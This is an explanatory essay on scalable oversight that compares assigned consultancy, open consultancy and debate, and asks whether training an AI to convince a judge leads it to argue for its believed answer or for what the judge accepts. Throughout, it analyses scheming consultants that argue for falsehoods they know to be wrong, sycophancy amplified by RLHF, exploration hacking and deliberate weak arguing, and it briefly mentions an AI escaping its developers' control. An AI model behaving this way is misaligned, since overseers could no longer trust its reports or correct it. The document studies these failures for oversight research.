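# Training AI consultants and debaters to argue for the side they believe or the side that convinces

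## The question and the protocols in which it arises

Consultancy and debate are methods that a person or a weaker AI model can use to try to get correct answers from an AI that knows more. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer to a question, while in debate two AIs argue against each other. A judge hears the arguments and decides which answer to accept. Both methods are studied as part of scalable oversight, which seeks ways of supervising AI systems that still work when the systems know more than their supervisors. Developers can also use the judge's decisions to train the AI through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. They reward the AI for convincing the judge, and this shapes how it argues.

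Training may also shape which answer the AI argues for. An AI that can pick its side and is rewarded only for convincing the judge could learn to argue either for what it believes is true or for whatever this judge accepts most readily. On many questions both lead to the same answer, so a good record of correct answers is not enough to tell which the AI has learned.

### One question under three rules

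*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which large language models (LLMs) argued over more than a thousand questions, 128 from each of nine tasks, with weaker models as judges. One question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debaters, two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an article that answers it, but the judge did not. The article states that the common bile duct begins where the cystic duct joins the common hepatic duct, so the answer is no. Both debaters quoted that statement. One argued that two ducts that unite to form a third are separate structures, and the other argued that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing.

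The side-selection rule fixes which answer an AI argues for, and so which of these cases the judge hears. Under assignment, a coin toss decides, so half the time the AI argues that the two ducts are the same. If the AI argues for what it believes, it says they are separate, because it has read the article. If it argues for the answer it expects to convince, its choice depends on the judge. Most judges would probably find the quoted sentence decisive, so the AI would again argue that the ducts are separate. But if the judge half remembers a diagram in which bile runs from the gallbladder to the gut through a single tube, "they are the same" may be easier to argue, and the AI would then argue for that, even though it has read the same article and holds the same belief.

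### Who speaks, and who is rewarded for what

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced assigned consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and first ran it with human experts as consultants. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the expert had read and the judge had not. The consultant receives one of two answers to defend, with a 50% chance of each. The judge and consultant then take turns, with the judge asking questions and the consultant replying with arguments and short certified quotations from the story. The judge decides when to stop.

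The even split between correct and incorrect answers has two purposes. First, Michael and colleagues wanted a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training models on people's ratings of their outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, and a consultant who must defend a falsehood half the time makes that danger explicit. Second, the split keeps the comparison with debate fair. As one of the experimenters explained in a reply to *Open consultancy*, the 2024 post discussed below, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything.

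In open consultancy the consultant chooses the answer it argues for. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a training procedure with these steps:

1. The consultant picks a side.
2. The consultant writes a justification for that side.
3. The judge states how likely it is that the side is correct, and this number is the consultant's reward.

Roger's version of assigned consultancy differs only in the first step, where the side is picked at random. A judge who trusted the consultant because it chose its own side would soon give the full reward every time, and training could have no further effect. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if the side had been picked at random.

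Debate is older than either form of consultancy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and the judge must name one winner, so the agents compete even if they state the same answer. In present terms this is fully open debate, in which both debaters choose which answer to argue for.

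The later experiments mostly removed the choice of which answer to defend. Michael and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite answers at random. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge, the first debater and the second debater then speak in turn until the judge ends the session. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who reaches 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

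Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, adapted both protocols to language models and fixed the length at three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, seeing each other's arguments only from earlier rounds. The judge read the whole transcript after the last round. In consultancy, they ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side.

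Kenton and colleagues kept most of this design and added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses its answer and the other, the antagonist, must argue for the opposite answer. They left fully open debate to future work.

"Open" protocols differ in how the AI's side is chosen. In Roger's proposal, the consultant chooses under pressure to convince. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the AI's chosen answer is the one the model gives when asked the question directly. The team generated no new arguments for its open protocols, but reused transcripts in which sides had been assigned at random. For consultancy, it kept only those where the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. For debate, it labelled the debater with the matching answer as the protagonist. The prompts also told each consultant that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. These transcripts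 can show how a judge responds to an AI that argues for the side it believes, but not which side an AI would take after training to convince.

### Truth, belief and convincingness

Three properties of an answer are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the AI believes it, and how convincing it is. The AI's believed side is the answer it gives when someone asks it directly and it has nothing to gain from persuading anyone. "Belief" here means only that measured answer, and the argument doesn't depend on what else, if anything, goes on in the AI. An answer's convincingness is how likely a given judge, under a given protocol, is to accept the best argument the AI can make for it.

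To state the rules exactly for a question with two answers, let *b* be the believed side, *b′* the other answer, and *c*(*a*) the convincingness of answer *a*.

- Assignment picks *b* or *b′* by chance.
- Belief picks *b*.
- Expected convincingness picks whichever answer has the higher *c*, as far as the AI can estimate it.

An AI that follows the last rule argues against its own belief exactly when it estimates that *c*(*b′*) is greater than *c*(*b*). None of the three rules uses the truth as an input, so the truth can affect the choice only by shaping what the AI believes or by making one answer easier to defend.

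How convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge hears. Akbir Khan, the first author of the debate study above, argued against Roger that the same argument may persuade a judge who hears it alone but fail with one who also hears the reply. In a debate between two answers the judge must pick one, so the chances that the judge accepts each answer add up to 1. In consultancy they need not, because a judge may accept whichever answer the consultant presents.

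The judge's lean, the answer the judge favours before hearing any argument, also matters here because it makes that answer easier to argue for, whatever the evidence. Michael and colleagues used stories the judge had not read, so the judge could not guess the facts and usually had little lean. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges would rarely start so close to 50% on questions about medicine or politics.

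Measuring persuasiveness does not require knowing the truth either. Khan and colleagues count how often the judge picks a debater's answer, then swap the sides so that neither debater benefits from having the easier answer, and average the results. The debater that wins more than half of these debates is the more persuasive one. The same win rate could come from a debater that argues well for true answers or from one that argues well for any answer.

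Belief can be right or wrong, and the AI can argue for it or against it, which gives four cases.

| The AI's belief | The AI argues for | The judge hears a case for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | its belief | the correct answer | None, provided the judge accepts it |
| Right | the other answer | the wrong answer | Extracting knowledge: the AI knows the answer and withholds it |
| Wrong | its belief | the wrong answer | Catching mistakes: the AI is sincere and the judge must notice the error |
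| Wrong | the other answer | the correct answer | Extracting knowledge: the answer is right, but it misreports what the AI believes |

Someone who wants to extract the AI's knowledge cares whether the AI argues for what it believes, so they look at the second and fourth cases. The fourth is easy to miss because it is counted as a correct answer. But an AI that argues for the correct answer because the judge happens to favour it will argue for a false one when the judge favours that instead.

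Someone who wants to catch the AI's mistakes cares most about the third case, and requiring the AI to always argue for its belief would not prevent it. When Kenton and colleagues added the open protocols, they were worried that an AI that already believes a wrong answer might talk a weaker judge into it, and that training on the judge's verdicts would then strengthen the mistake. The second case matters to this person too, because the judge again hears an argument for a wrong answer, though there the AI could have given the right one.

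### Two ways to read off an answer

After the arguments, either the judge's verdict or the side the consultant chose can count as the answer. In assigned consultancy only the verdict is useful, since a side assigned at random carries no information. In open consultancy both are available, and they can differ widely.

Suppose a consultant chooses the correct answer on 90 of 100 two-answer questions, and the judge accepts 80% of its arguments whether they are right or wrong. Following the consultant's choice gives 90 correct answers. Following the judge's verdict gives 74, because the judge accepts 72 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 2 of the 10 wrong ones. A more discerning judge, who rejects only 3 of the correct answers and 7 of the wrong ones, reaches 94. The verdict is more accurate than the consultant's choice when the judge rejects more wrong answers than correct ones.

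Roger uses the judge only during training, when the consultant learns from the judge's scores. Afterwards, a user asks the consultant which side it would defend and takes that as the final answer. Irving and colleagues had allowed for a similar shortcut, in which users of the trained system stop once the agents have stated their answers and skip the debate. Both shortcuts rest on the hope that training has made the AI's choice of answer trustworthy, so what the AI learns to choose directly affects whether they work.

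Kenton and colleagues report the judge's verdict instead. Zachary Kenton later explained in a discussion with Roger that his team wanted to know what feedback a consultant would receive in training, for which the verdict is the relevant quantity. The alternative would also have been uninformative in their data, because their open consultant's side is by construction its direct answer, so trusting the consultant would only reproduce its score on ordinary question answering.

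### Where the question comes from

In his post of 12 March 2024, Roger argued that even AIs that might be scheming (working against their overseers while appearing to cooperate) could be allowed to choose their side, provided that training pushed them to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues presented their study on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, on 8 July 2024, and Roger discussed their open protocols in the comments.

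In that exchange, Kenton said he was interested in protocols that reward an AI for arguing the side it believes, or the side that convinces best, and in how each would affect the judge. His team was aiming to use such protocols, for example fully open debate, in its next project. Roger replied that he most wanted to see an experiment in which a consultant is trained to be as convincing as possible and chooses its own side. The experiment would test whether the consultant eventually argues for an answer it thinks is wrong because that answer is easier to defend, or simply learns to argue for what it thinks is true.

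No one appears to have published a version of that experiment that compares the consultant's choices with its beliefs. The evidence so far comes from similar set-ups, and people who have thought about it disagree about what result to expect.

Roger expects that training a model to be convincing will generally lead it to argue for the answer it believes, because the truth is usually easier to argue for. Khan's objection and the worry about RLHF that led Michael and colleagues to design consultancy both support the view that a lone consultant will learn to argue for whatever the judge accepts, since nobody is there to expose a plausible falsehood. According to a view that goes back to Irving and colleagues, adding an opponent makes the believed side the better choice, because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

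## The case that training for convincingness draws out the believed answer

In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that an AI under pressure to convince will pick whichever side is easier to argue, even if the AI is working against its overseers. He expects the true side to be easier to argue on most questions.

The argument is about the correct answer, but it also applies to the believed answer because Roger has in mind an AI that knows which answer is correct. In his discussion with Kenton, he described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its mistakes.

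### Picking the side that is easier to argue

Let *c_c* be the convincingness of the best argument the AI can make for the correct answer, and *c_i* that of its best argument for the incorrect answer. A consultant that knows both numbers and wants only to convince the judge picks the correct side exactly when *c_c* is greater than *c_i*. Roger claims that training pushes even a scheming consultant towards arguing for the more convincing side, because it earns less reward whenever it argues for the other side to serve some private aim, and training makes that choice rarer.

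In assigned consultancy, the verdict is right if the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one. Each side is assigned half the time, so the chance of a right verdict is (*c_c* + 1 − *c_i*)/2. If the judge accepts the best argument for the correct answer 90% of the time (*c_c* = 0.9) and the best argument for the incorrect answer 70% of the time (*c_i* = 0.7), assigned consultancy gives the right verdict 60% of the time. The open consultant picks the correct side every time, because it only needs to know which answer the judge is more likely to accept. If the two rates are swapped, assigned consultancy gives the right verdict 40% of the time, and the open consultant never picks the correct side.

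The protocols differ so much because in open consultancy, the consultant compares both sides before arguing for one. In assigned consultancy, the judge has to make the comparison after hearing only one argument, which, as Roger notes, requires knowing how convincing a correct answer normally sounds.

When *c_c* equals *c_i* (a tie), a hostile consultant in open consultancy loses no reward by arguing for the wrong answer. It can therefore be wrong every time, while assigned consultancy still gets 50% right. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the judge always accepts the correct answer and rejects the incorrect one, and the other 40 are ties. Assigned consultancy gets 80 right on average, while open consultancy with a hostile consultant gets 60.

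Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was a tie should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. This requires the overseers to recognise such questions in advance, which he thinks they should be able to do. After Khan objected that the truth isn't guaranteed an advantage when the judge hears only one side, Roger conceded that he may have overstated how much better open consultancy is than assigned consultancy. His post now says that open consultancy is "usually" more effective, instead of "always".

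The advantage truth needs depends on how closely the consultant follows its reward. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measure this advantage, *d*, as the log of the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an argument for it, minus the same quantity for the false answer. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, *d* is about 0.29. They suppose that the AI argues for the true answer with probability exp(*d*/β)/(1 + exp(*d*/β)), where β describes how loosely it follows the reward. As β approaches zero, the AI always picks the side with the higher reward, but at β = 1 it argues for the truth only 57% of the time in this example. In a small test on school maths problems, where models were instructed to argue each side, truth had an advantage in consultancy, but it was only about a quarter as large as in debate.

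### Noise that the consultant cannot foresee

A judge's reaction also depends on things unrelated to the truth, such as wording or mood. Roger's first toy model includes this noise, and in that model open consultancy has a large advantage over debate.

Convincingness needs a scale with no upper or lower limit, such as log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the side the AI is arguing for. It is zero when the judge is undecided. The convincingness of the correct answer is normally distributed with mean +*e*, and that of the incorrect answer with mean −*e*. Both have the same standard deviation *s*, which is much larger than *e*. The correct answer is therefore slightly easier to argue for on average, but on any single question random variation can easily outweigh this advantage.

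Roger makes three further assumptions, which he calls somewhat unrealistic:

- The noise on one side is independent of the noise on the other.
- The consultant cannot predict the noise.
- Hearing the two arguments together does not change how convincing either one is.

In a debate, the judge picks the correct answer when *c_c* is greater than *c_i*. The difference *c_c* − *c_i* averages 2*e* and has a standard deviation of √2 *s*, so the judge is right with probability Φ(√2 *e*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If *e* is a tenth of *s*, the judge is right 55.6% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

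The open consultant has information only about the averages, so arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward on every question. It therefore argues for the correct answer every time, and anyone who adopts its choice is always right.

This advantage depends on using the consultant's choice as the answer. Suppose people instead used the judge's verdict on the consultant's one argument, and the judge accepted any argument that scored above zero. The verdict would be right with probability Φ(*e*/*s*), or 54%, the same as in assigned consultancy. The judge is just as unreliable in training, but the consultant learns from its judgements on many questions, so the noise averages out.

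The consultant's belief matters here too, because it can learn that correct answers earn more reward only if it can tell which answers are correct. Training therefore rewards it for arguing for the side it believes. This need not take long to learn. If *e* is a tenth of *s*, the difference in average reward would reach two standard errors after about 200 judgements of arguments for each kind of answer, enough to distinguish it from noise.

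If the consultant can foresee all the noise, it argues for the correct answer only when *c_c* is actually greater than *c_i*, which happens 55.6% of the time. Its choice is then no more accurate than the verdict in a debate.

A simple extension of Roger's model covers the cases in between, which Roger does not work out. The extension splits the noise on each side into a part that the consultant foresees, with standard deviation *r* × *s*, and an independent part that it doesn't. The fraction *r* runs from 0, for a consultant that foresees none of the noise, to 1, for one that foresees all of it. The consultant picks the side with the higher expected convincingness, which is the correct side with probability Φ(√2 *e*/(*r s*)). The table gives the results when *e* is a tenth of *s*.

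| Fraction of the noise foreseen (*r*) | How often it argues for the correct answer | Average convincingness of its arguments, in units of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.57 |

The better the consultant predicts the judge, the less often it argues for the truth. Even at *r* = 0.5, where it predicts only a quarter of the variance in the judge's reactions, it argues for the wrong answer on 39% of questions. Its arguments are also almost three times as convincing on average as those of a consultant that can't predict the judge's reactions at all. Training for convincingness therefore rewards the consultant for learning to predict the judge, which weakens its tendency to argue for the truth.

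A larger advantage for the truth offsets this effect. If *e* equals *s*, even a consultant that predicts all the noise argues for the correct answer 92% of the time. Roger's argument works best where the truth is clearly easier to defend, or where the consultant knows the subject much better than it knows the judge.

Roger relied on this kind of ignorance, expecting models of the size researchers used in 2024 to be fairly bad at predicting when the wrong answer would be easier to argue. He later described an experiment that needed fewer resources, in which a consultant generates eight arguments for each side and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. He called it somewhat unrealistic because the consultant in effect has a perfect model of the judge, as in the table's bottom row. Neither point shows what would happen in a long training run against one unchanging judge, where the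 consultant has many chances to learn the judge's habits.

### A judge with hidden gaps, and an answer that takes work

Roger's second toy model also depends on what the consultant doesn't know about the judge. It resembles experiments on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with long texts, in which the AI supports its answer with quotations. In the model, the judge reads only Spanish, and very few of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the correct side convinces the judge completely, while any other quotation leaves the judge 50% confident in each side. The consultant doesn't know that the judge reads only Spanish, so whether the judge recognises the right answer seems random to it.

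Suppose 2% of the texts are in Spanish. In a debate, the judge gets those right and guesses on the rest, so accuracy is 51%. An open consultant expects a score of 0.51 for arguing the correct side and at best 0.50 for the incorrect one. The difference is tiny, but it always favours the correct side, so the consultant chooses correctly every time.

If the consultant learned that the judge reads only Spanish, it would face a tie on 98% of the texts. It could then argue for wrong answers on all of these without losing any reward, so the training would not correct it.

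His third model is about questions that the consultant must work through before it has any belief about the answer, such as whether a complicated mathematical statement is true when only a long calculation can settle it. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support the other side. A consultant that may choose its side after reasoning can do the calculation first and then argue for whatever the result supports. Roger calls this version "CoT-before" open consultancy, after chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The judge could encourage such calculations by treating them as a sign of good faith when their outcome isn't obvious at the start.

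This model provides the most direct argument that training for convincingness draws out the believed answer. The consultant starts with no side to defend, and the reasoning that persuades the judge also gives the consultant its belief. But the judge must be able to tell a real calculation from one the consultant wrote to fit an answer it had already picked.

Julian Michael, the first author of the study that introduced assigned consultancy, replied that none of this is unique to consultancy. When developers train an AI through debate, the reward for winning should also influence which answer it chooses to defend, and the AI can reason before choosing. Roger agreed that debate has the same benefits when it provides the training reward. Roger's toy models therefore show an advantage for consultancy over debates with assigned sides, in which the judge's verdict is the final answer.

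He also suggested two ways of combining the methods. In "distilled debate", an AI predicts how a debate would end, and people take the prediction as their answer. This removes much of the judge's noise and still takes account of how each side would answer the other, but people can no longer follow the final decision. In the other, the judge of an ordinary debate can also read the open consultant's reasoning. A person or trusted model then makes the final decision, but more of the judge's noise remains than in distilled debate.

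### How close this comes to ordinary training

Roger observes that open consultancy is almost the same as the RLHF used to teach models to follow instructions. In RLHF, too, the model chooses its own answer, and a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the output. On questions that need a justification, a high-scoring output will usually be one that is convincing to the reward model.

He names two differences. Reward models usually score other qualities besides convincingness. They also learn from examples that include correct answers to questions of the same kind, so they may have memorised the right answers and may score outputs against them. Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers people don't know, so a reward model can't have memorised those answers from its examples. A chatbot that gives true answers after RLHF is therefore weak evidence for Roger's argument,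 because its training may have rewarded agreement with memorised answers.

The comparison also makes RLHF look less bad than the worst case that Michael and colleagues modeled with assigned consultancy. In Roger's version, the consultant defends falsehoods only if they earn more reward than the truth, and how often they do is an empirical question.

Roger asked researchers to compare debate with open consultancy instead of assigned consultancy, and some have done so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main baseline because requiring a consultant to defend answers it doesn't endorse makes consultancy look artificially weak. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no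 difference in the other two. But their comparison doesn't test Roger's claim about what a consultant chooses after training, because they prompted existing models without training them and scored the judge's verdict, not the consultant's choice.

### What Roger predicted

In *Open consultancy*, Roger gave a 0.7 probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. The prediction applies to RL training without techniques that make it easier for the consultant to fit the judge's judgements. Excluding these techniques fits the noise model, since they would raise *r*. He expected the effect to be especially strong if the model had no private space for reasoning and had to write out its thinking before answering.

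He gave a 50% probability that the version with reasoning first would also beat both alternatives on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The consultant would again be trained with RL, and the judge would be less capable than the consultant or have fewer resources.

Roger based these predictions partly on the data of Khan and colleagues, in which consultants were more convincing when they argued for the correct answer. The gap in win rates narrowed as the researchers selected more strongly for persuasive arguments, but he expected the gap to grow in log odds, which he considers the natural scale for rewarding convincingness. For example, suppose the judge at first assigns the consultant's answer a probability of 90% when it is correct and 80% when it is wrong, and better arguments raise these to 99% and 97%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2, but in log odds it rises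 from about 0.8 to 1.1.

The choice of scale therefore affects what training rewards. Roger describes a training procedure that uses the judge's probability as the reward, and on that scale the correct side's lead over the wrong side shrinks in this example. His expectation about the gap supports the predictions more strongly if developers reward log odds.

No one appears to have run either test. The nearest comparison points the other way, though it used mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a lone model learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, while debate largely prevented this.

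Even if open consultancy won, the reward for convincingness might not be the cause. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, before any such training. A model like this could score well after training because it already tended to argue for the correct answer.

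### When the method fails

Roger lists three situations in which open consultancy will fail, and he thinks debate will fail in them too. Starting from debate, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) reach closely matching conditions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that does research inside an AI company.

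An AI could cause a catastrophe with only a few actions, and a consultant can argue for a convenient falsehood a few times before the lower reward changes its behaviour. Debaters can do the same if the one with the inconvenient side argues badly on purpose. Further training would eventually remove this behaviour, but perhaps too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes do little harm and training continues while the system is in use.

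Training can also fail because it reinforces only what the AI tries. An AI that does not want training to reinforce a behaviour can avoid trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a consultant might never make a good argument for an inconvenient truth, and so never earn the higher reward it would bring. Adding an opponent may not solve this, because the two debaters may not want to beat each other. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that the AI is not passing up high rewards in this way, but they acknowledge that they do not yet know how to obtain it.

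Finally, an AI could become so persuasive that it argues for wrong answers as effectively as for correct ones. Then *c_c* and *c_i* would be equal on every question, and the consultant could choose any side without losing reward. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough to avoid this. Roger's argument holds only if the consultant is good enough to find the best case for the truth, but not so good that it can make an equally strong case against it.

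## The case that a lone consultant learns to argue for what the judge will accept

Roger's argument depends on the true answer being easier to argue for even when the judge hears only one side. In a reply to Roger in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, Akbir Khan accepts that truth may have this advantage in debate, but he thinks Roger has extended the idea to consultancy without justification.

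### A judge who accepts both proofs

For example, Khan says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational (a fraction of two whole numbers) and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert judge in consultancy would accept either.

A consultant could argue that √3 is a fraction because 1.7, 1.73 and 1.732 are all fractions, and adding more decimals gets as close to √3 as one likes. This argument fails because a sequence of fractions can approach a number that isn't a fraction. The correct proof that √3 isn't a fraction supposes that √3 = *p*/*q* in lowest terms, which gives *p*² = 3*q*². Then 3 must divide *p*, and so also *q*, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. A judge with little mathematics may find the first argument easier to follow, and in consultancy nobody points out its flaw.

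A judge might therefore accept the correct proof 85% of the time and the incorrect one 90% of the time. This could not happen in a debate, where the two rates must add up to 100%.

This difference affects the judge's verdict but doesn't determine which side an open consultant picks. If the rates were 90% for the correct proof and 85% for the incorrect one, the judge would be far too trusting, but the consultant would get more reward by arguing for the truth. Roger was right to reply that he was not convinced the judge's calibration was a problem. Khan's point about the opponent's reply is stronger, because once someone explains the flaw in the decimals argument, its 90% rate may fall sharply. Without that reply, the consultant does best by arguing that √3 is rational.

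Khan expects this to matter most in scalable oversight, where the judge knows much less than the AI. He thinks open consultancy is a better baseline for AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AIs that may be scheming. The main difficulties there are the AI's intentions and the limited budget for checking its work.

Experiments give some support to both men. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges were 54% accurate in assigned consultancy and 76% accurate in debate. When the consultant argues for each side equally often, 54% accuracy means that judges accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Human judges were 78% accurate in consultancy, a gap of 56 points by the same calculation. Correct answers had an advantage on average without an opposing debater, but its size depended heavily on who was judging.

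The form of consultancy matters too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a small advantage for truth when the judge could question the consultant, about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. The advantage was 1.23 when the judge instead read a single argument for one side, which is closer to Roger's proposal, and about 1.4 in debate. But the judge also scored 1.24 with no argument. It could often solve these school maths problems alone, so the single-argument result is weak evidence about judges who need the consultant's help.

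### A consultant that knows the judge's lean

Khan's objection has a more general form. If the judge leans towards a wrong answer and the consultant knows it, the consultant will often do best by agreeing. It then uses its expertise to find good reasons for what the judge already thinks.

Economists have studied the same problem among employees. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor's judgement determines their pay. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss wants to estimate some number, and an employee can work to get a better estimate than the boss has. If nobody will learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

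This reward can produce honest reports as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. Suppose the employee measures the number as 100. The boss is trying to estimate the same number, so 100 is also a reasonable guess at the boss's estimate, and the employee reports it. If the employee overhears that the boss believes the number is 80, the report that earns the most reward becomes 80, even though the measurement hasn't changed.

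Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Developers who train a consultant on the judge's verdicts can't drop the reward, because the training consists of rewarding the consultant for convincing the judge.

Unlike this employee, a consultant can also try to change the judge's mind, so it may do better by arguing for the right answer even when the judge leans towards the wrong one. If the judge's lean comes from a half-remembered diagram of the bile ducts, and a clear quotation would make the judge drop it, the consultant still gets a higher reward for arguing for the truth. It gains from agreeing with a mistaken judge only when even the best argument for the right answer would not change the judge's mind.

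### An average advantage with exceptions

Even if the truth is easier to argue for on average, a judge may stubbornly lean toward the wrong answer on some questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the consultant always knows which is correct. On 80% of questions, the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.5 if it is incorrect. On the other 20%, the judge leans the wrong way, and these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7.

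Averaged over all questions, the judge accepts correct answers with probability 0.72 and incorrect ones with probability 0.54. But a consultant that can tell the two kinds of question apart gets the most reward by arguing for the correct answer on the 80% and the incorrect answer on the 20%. The table compares this policy with always arguing for the correct answer and with assigned consultancy. When the judge rejects an answer, the other one counts as the verdict.

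| How the consultant's side is chosen | Average reward | Judge accuracy | How often the consultant's side is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the correct answer | 0.72 | 72% | 100% |
| Whichever answer is more convincing | 0.78 | 70% | 80% |
| Assigned at random | 0.63 | 59% | 50% |

The consultant gains 0.06 in reward by arguing against its own belief on a fifth of the questions. Judge accuracy falls by only two points, because the judge was already getting most of those questions wrong, so someone who monitored only the verdicts could easily miss the change. If the answer is instead taken to be the side the consultant argues for, as Roger proposes, accuracy falls by 20 points.

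Khan said that assigned consultancy beats open consultancy when the wrong answer is easier to argue for, because a scheming consultant will use every such chance. In this example he is right about the 20% of questions like that, where the verdict is correct 35% of the time under assigned consultancy and 30% under open consultancy. Over all questions, open consultancy still does better. The example therefore supports Roger's preference for open consultancy, but it also shows that an average advantage for truth isn't enough to make the consultant argue for what it believes.

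Training could also make the consultant more honest and less honest at the same time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that raises a model's reward while penalising it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*k* × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where *k* is larger when training puts more weight on reward.

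To apply this formula to the example, suppose the consultant starts by arguing for the wrong answer 10% of the time on every question. In the table, the response is the consultant's choice of side, and the reward is the probability that the judge accepts that side.

| Strength of training (*k*) | Wrong side, ordinary questions | Wrong side, questions with a wrong lean | Wrong side, all questions |
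|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 4% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 69% | 14% |
| Very large | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Light training reduces the total number of wrong choices because the improvement on ordinary questions outweighs the increase in wrong choices on the rest. Further training reverses this. If the experiment stopped early, the total alone would suggest that rewarding convincingness makes the consultant more truthful, even though training had already doubled the rate of wrong choices on questions where the judge leans the wrong way.

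The result also depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer at the start. If it did so only 1% of the time, it would reach 17% at *k* = 10 on the questions with a wrong lean, instead of 69%. Models that start out honest may therefore stay mostly honest through a good deal of training because of that starting point rather than the reward.

Shapira and colleagues also found a similar split between questions in real reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user suggested. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

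They then drew several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Drawing more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on prompts where correction had scored higher. The invented example follows the same pattern.

But these models were answering users, not arguing before a judge, and the prompt stated the mistaken belief. Reward models in the study rated the true answer higher on most questions and the false one higher on a sizeable minority. The study didn't test how large that minority would be for a judge who reads a consultant's best argument for the truth.

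### Roger's answers

Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, largely because it often matters how arguments interact. He thought this especially likely if the AIs gain little from reasoning in writing before they choose a side. But he was unsure when, and for which tasks, the difference would start to matter, and he called this an empirical question.

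The 20% in the example is invented, and the real share of questions with a lean that the truth cannot overcome would have to be measured. If it were 1%, the consultant would argue for its belief on 99% of questions, which might be good enough for many uses. This answer narrows Roger's claim but doesn't refute Khan's, because the consultant's honesty could still vary from task to task. How much the exceptions matter also depends on what the AI is doing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could let an AI copy itself out of its developers' control.

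In the example, the overseers could follow Roger's advice and toss a coin on the 20% of questions where the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones. If they took the consultant's choice on the rest, they would be right 90% of the time instead of 80%.

The overseers could find these questions by testing the judge on similar ones whose answers they already know. *Open consultancy* proposes using such questions to train the judge, which might also correct some of the leans. But testing works only if the judge's mistakes fall into recognisable groups. If they were spread evenly across subjects, every subject would show the same reassuring averages of 0.72 and 0.54, and the overseers would find nothing to exclude. They also can't rely on the judge to report the problem, because someone with a mistaken lean may feel quite sure. This answer, too, narrows the claim, to questions where people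 already know a good deal about the judge's mistakes.

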